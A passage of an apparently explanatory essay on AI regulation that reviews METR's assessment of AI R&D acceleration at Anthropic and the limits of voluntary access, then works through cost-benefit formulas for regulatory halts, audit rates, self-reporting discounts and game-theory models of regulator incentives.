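METR's eleven-week study, which started before that announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models or internal systems.

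The scores of internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities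 filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, although Anthropic based its statement on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

METR (2026) had already used its access to identify weak evidence in Anthropic's February report. It found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model.

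The public can't check much of METR's November assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR (2025) had judged the redactions in an earlier report on sabotage risk to be justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Redaction was probably a bigger problem in the November assessment because evidence about how fast a company trains better models is more useful to its competitors than evidence about whether a model might sabotage its work.

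Critics doubt that voluntary access can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The November assessment is some evidence that METR isn't deferential, because METR publicly disagreed with the company that hosted it. But it doesn't resolve the problem of withdrawal, since a developer with something serious to hide could refuse such an arrangement or end it.

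A legal power to compel access would solve that problem, because a regulator could demand the redacted evidence and act on it without publishing it. For similar reasons, Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. The EU could use some of the same experts, because the Commission can appoint independent evaluators and METR already gives the Commission's AI Office technical assistance.

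However, the power to compel access doesn't give a regulator a reliable way to measure risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready. She argues that companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could verify, so the public would have to trust the auditor's private judgement. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself. Her argument applies more strongly to judgements about how dangerous a model is than to simple facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported.

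### When to order a halt

A halt is worth ordering when the harm it is likely to prevent, plus the deterrence it adds, exceeds its cost. Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that the developer has committed the suspected violation, and v the harm that a halt would then prevent. Let K be the cost of the halt to everyone affected, and G the value of better behaviour by other developers. The regulator should halt when

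qv + G > K.

G can be negative. A justified halt shows other developers that violations are expensive, while a mistaken one shows them that compliance offers no protection. If a justified halt adds G₁ and a mistaken one takes away G₂, the rule becomes

q > (K + G₂) / (v + G₁ + G₂).

Suppose a halt costs €30 million and would prevent €100 million of harm if there is a violation. Suppose also that a justified halt adds €20 million in deterrence, while a mistaken one destroys €10 million. The regulator should then halt if it thinks a violation is at least 31% likely, compared with 30% if the halt had no effect on other developers. Deterrence hardly changes the decision here because the expected gain from a justified halt and the expected loss from a mistaken one nearly cancel, so the regulator would have little reason to halt a model mainly to make an example of its developer.

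The size of the possible harm matters much more. If that harm is 1,000, the threshold falls to 4%. A brief pause also needs less evidence than a long halt. If a pause causes a loss of 3, the threshold for preventing harm of 100 is 10%, provided the regulator can establish the facts during the pause and extend it if the danger is real.

The regulator should compare a halt with the best milder measure as well as with doing nothing. If a full halt would prevent 100 units of harm at a cost of 30, and switching off one feature would prevent 90 at a cost of 5, the full halt would prevent only 10 more units at an extra cost of 25.

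### The damage from wrongful halts

Wrongful halts also weaken a developer's reason to comply. Let e be the chance in each period that a compliant developer suffers a wrongful halt and loses f. Complying then has an expected cost of ef, and the developer complies only if

pd(b + f) − ef ≥ b.

The table returns to the original example, with b = 10 and f = 90.

| Chance of a wrongful halt, e | Audit rate needed if audits find every violation | Audit rate needed if they find half |
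|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 29% |
| 10% | 19% | 38% |

An error rate of 5% raises the required audit rate by almost half. The earlier calculation of false alarms gave only 10.5%, because it assumed that errors arose only in audits, which were rare. But a halt can also follow a report from another company, as the American halt of June 2026 did, so a developer could be halted by mistake without being audited.

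The formula assumes that only compliant developers face this error. If undetected violators face the same 5% risk, the required rate returns to 10%, because complying adds no risk. Officials who halted models out of political hostility would probably affect both groups equally. But errors could fall mainly on compliant developers if they publish more about their models' faults, which would give officials more to misread.

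### Triggers, reasons, appeals and practice runs

A regulator can make mistakes less likely by stating in advance what would lead it to consider a halt. Conduct is a better trigger than a test score because methods for measuring risk are unsettled. Conduct that could trigger a halt includes refusing an evaluation, hiding an incident, or missing a deadline to repair a confirmed fault. Developers can anticipate and avoid such conduct, while a fixed score would tempt them to train models to pass the test.

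When a trigger is met, the law could require the regulator to order a halt within, say, five days or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would keep some of the force of the automatic delisting that persuaded China, while letting the regulator decline to order a halt when the trigger plainly doesn't fit the case.

A regulator can publish its reasons for a halt without revealing the details of a dangerous technique. It can still state which duty the developer broke, what kind of evidence the regulator relied on, and what would end the halt.

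A fast appeal limits the damage to a developer that did nothing wrong. If it cuts the loss from a wrongful halt from 90 to 20 and leaves the penalty for real violators unchanged, an error rate of 5% raises the required audit rate only to 11%. The appeal has to be decided within days, because most of the loss from a halt comes early if customers switch to a rival. American food law, for example, provides for a hearing within two days.

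Regulators and developers should also rehearse halts. A practice run before June might have revealed that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, and let officials draft a narrower order. Most rehearsals can be done on paper or on a test copy of the system, without interrupting service. They lower K by making a real halt more precise. They also show that the regulator can order one, though developers could still doubt that it would.

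### Keeping developers willing to report problems

Frequent punishment can discourage disclosure. If every reported incident leads to a full penalty, a developer will report only what it expects the regulator to discover anyway. Its staff may also stop looking for problems or writing them down, which would make later audits less effective.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) answered this concern in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They showed that a regulator can give people who report themselves a lower penalty than those it catches without weakening deterrence, as long as the lower penalty is about equal to what they would have expected if they had kept quiet.

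In the running example, suppose a developer has already broken the rules and has a 20% chance of being caught. If it stays silent, it has an 80% chance of keeping its gain of 10 and a 20% chance of losing 90, for an expected loss of 10. If it reports the violation, keeps the gain and pays a penalty of 20, it also ends up 10 worse off than if it had complied. A penalty slightly below 20 makes reporting better than staying silent, while still leaving the developer worse off than if it had complied. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating a developer that has confessed.

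The discount for self-reporting works only if audits make detection likely enough. If the chance of detection were only 2%, the penalty for a developer that reports itself would have to be below 2, and the developer would then gain from violating and confessing. The regulator also has to withdraw the discount once it begins investigating, or developers would wait to see whether anyone noticed. A reduced fine shouldn't protect a model that is still dangerous, and the regulator can forgive much of the penalty while still ordering the developer to switch off a faulty feature.

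### What game models find about regulators' incentives

These calculations assume that the regulator wants to do its job well. Researchers have used two models of AI regulation to study when that is true. Both use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied a market in which the government licenses private regulators to check AI companies. A regulator can invest in good detection tools or save the money, and companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop safely. Skipping safety work speeds up development but can cause a disaster, and a company caught skipping it has to slow down.

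Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Companies behave safely when they see a regulator that has invested in the ability to catch them, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounties. Its payoff in the model is −1, the cost of investing, while a regulator that didn't invest gets 0. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.

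Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator unless the government later discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a capable regulator that deters violations nets 0.2, while a careless one loses the payment and gets 0. In the simulations, many, but not all, regulators then invested. With a suitable payment, a detection rate of around 60% worked best. Higher rates also discouraged risks that society would have wanted companies to take.

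That percentage depends on invented values and shouldn't become a target. The simulations also had 50 companies copying one another, far more than the handful at the front of the industry. The argument about bounties is more robust because it follows from the order in which the players move. Governments should pay auditors for being able to find violations and should check their work by other means, since a good auditor may find very few violations.

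*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) added users, who decide whether to adopt AI. In its basic model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not the regulators enforce the rules. Because enforcement costs money, regulators always do better by neglecting it, however severe the penalties for developers.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helped somewhat but could produce a cycle. Unsafe development made enforcement profitable, which led developers to comply. Regulators then lost interest, and unsafe development returned. This result is less bleak than Bova and colleagues' finding on bounties, probably because developers here choose whether to develop safely without first seeing the regulator's effort.

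The cycle could end if users adopted AI only when the regulator had a good reputation. A regulator that neglected its work then lost its funding of 4. The threat of that loss was enough to make it enforce the rules when enforcement cost 0.5, but not when it cost 5. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out much of the race between AI companies. A public body such as the EU's AI Office also doesn't automatically lose its budget when people distrust a chatbot. Legislators and users could still hold it to account if it published which audits it had completed and what it had missed.

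### Early use or restraint

People who favour using strong powers early can cite the reputation models, the pulp mills that polluted less after a neighbour was fined, and the food companies that ignored repeated requests.

The case for restraint is that a new regulator makes more mistakes than an established one, because it has few precedents and doesn't yet know what normal practice looks like. Losing its first major case in court could also narrow its powers for years. Wills would have the regulator build expertise and offer guidance first, then escalate if serious risks emerge.

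The two sides disagree less about audits than about halts, because an unnecessary audit does little harm. A regulator can therefore start auditing and compelling access early and publicly, but order a halt only when the evidence is strong or the danger is very large.

Waiting becomes harmful once a developer openly defies the regulator. In the EU, a developer's refusal to be evaluated would make a good first case for a severe penalty, because the Commission could prove the refusal without settling how dangerous the model was.
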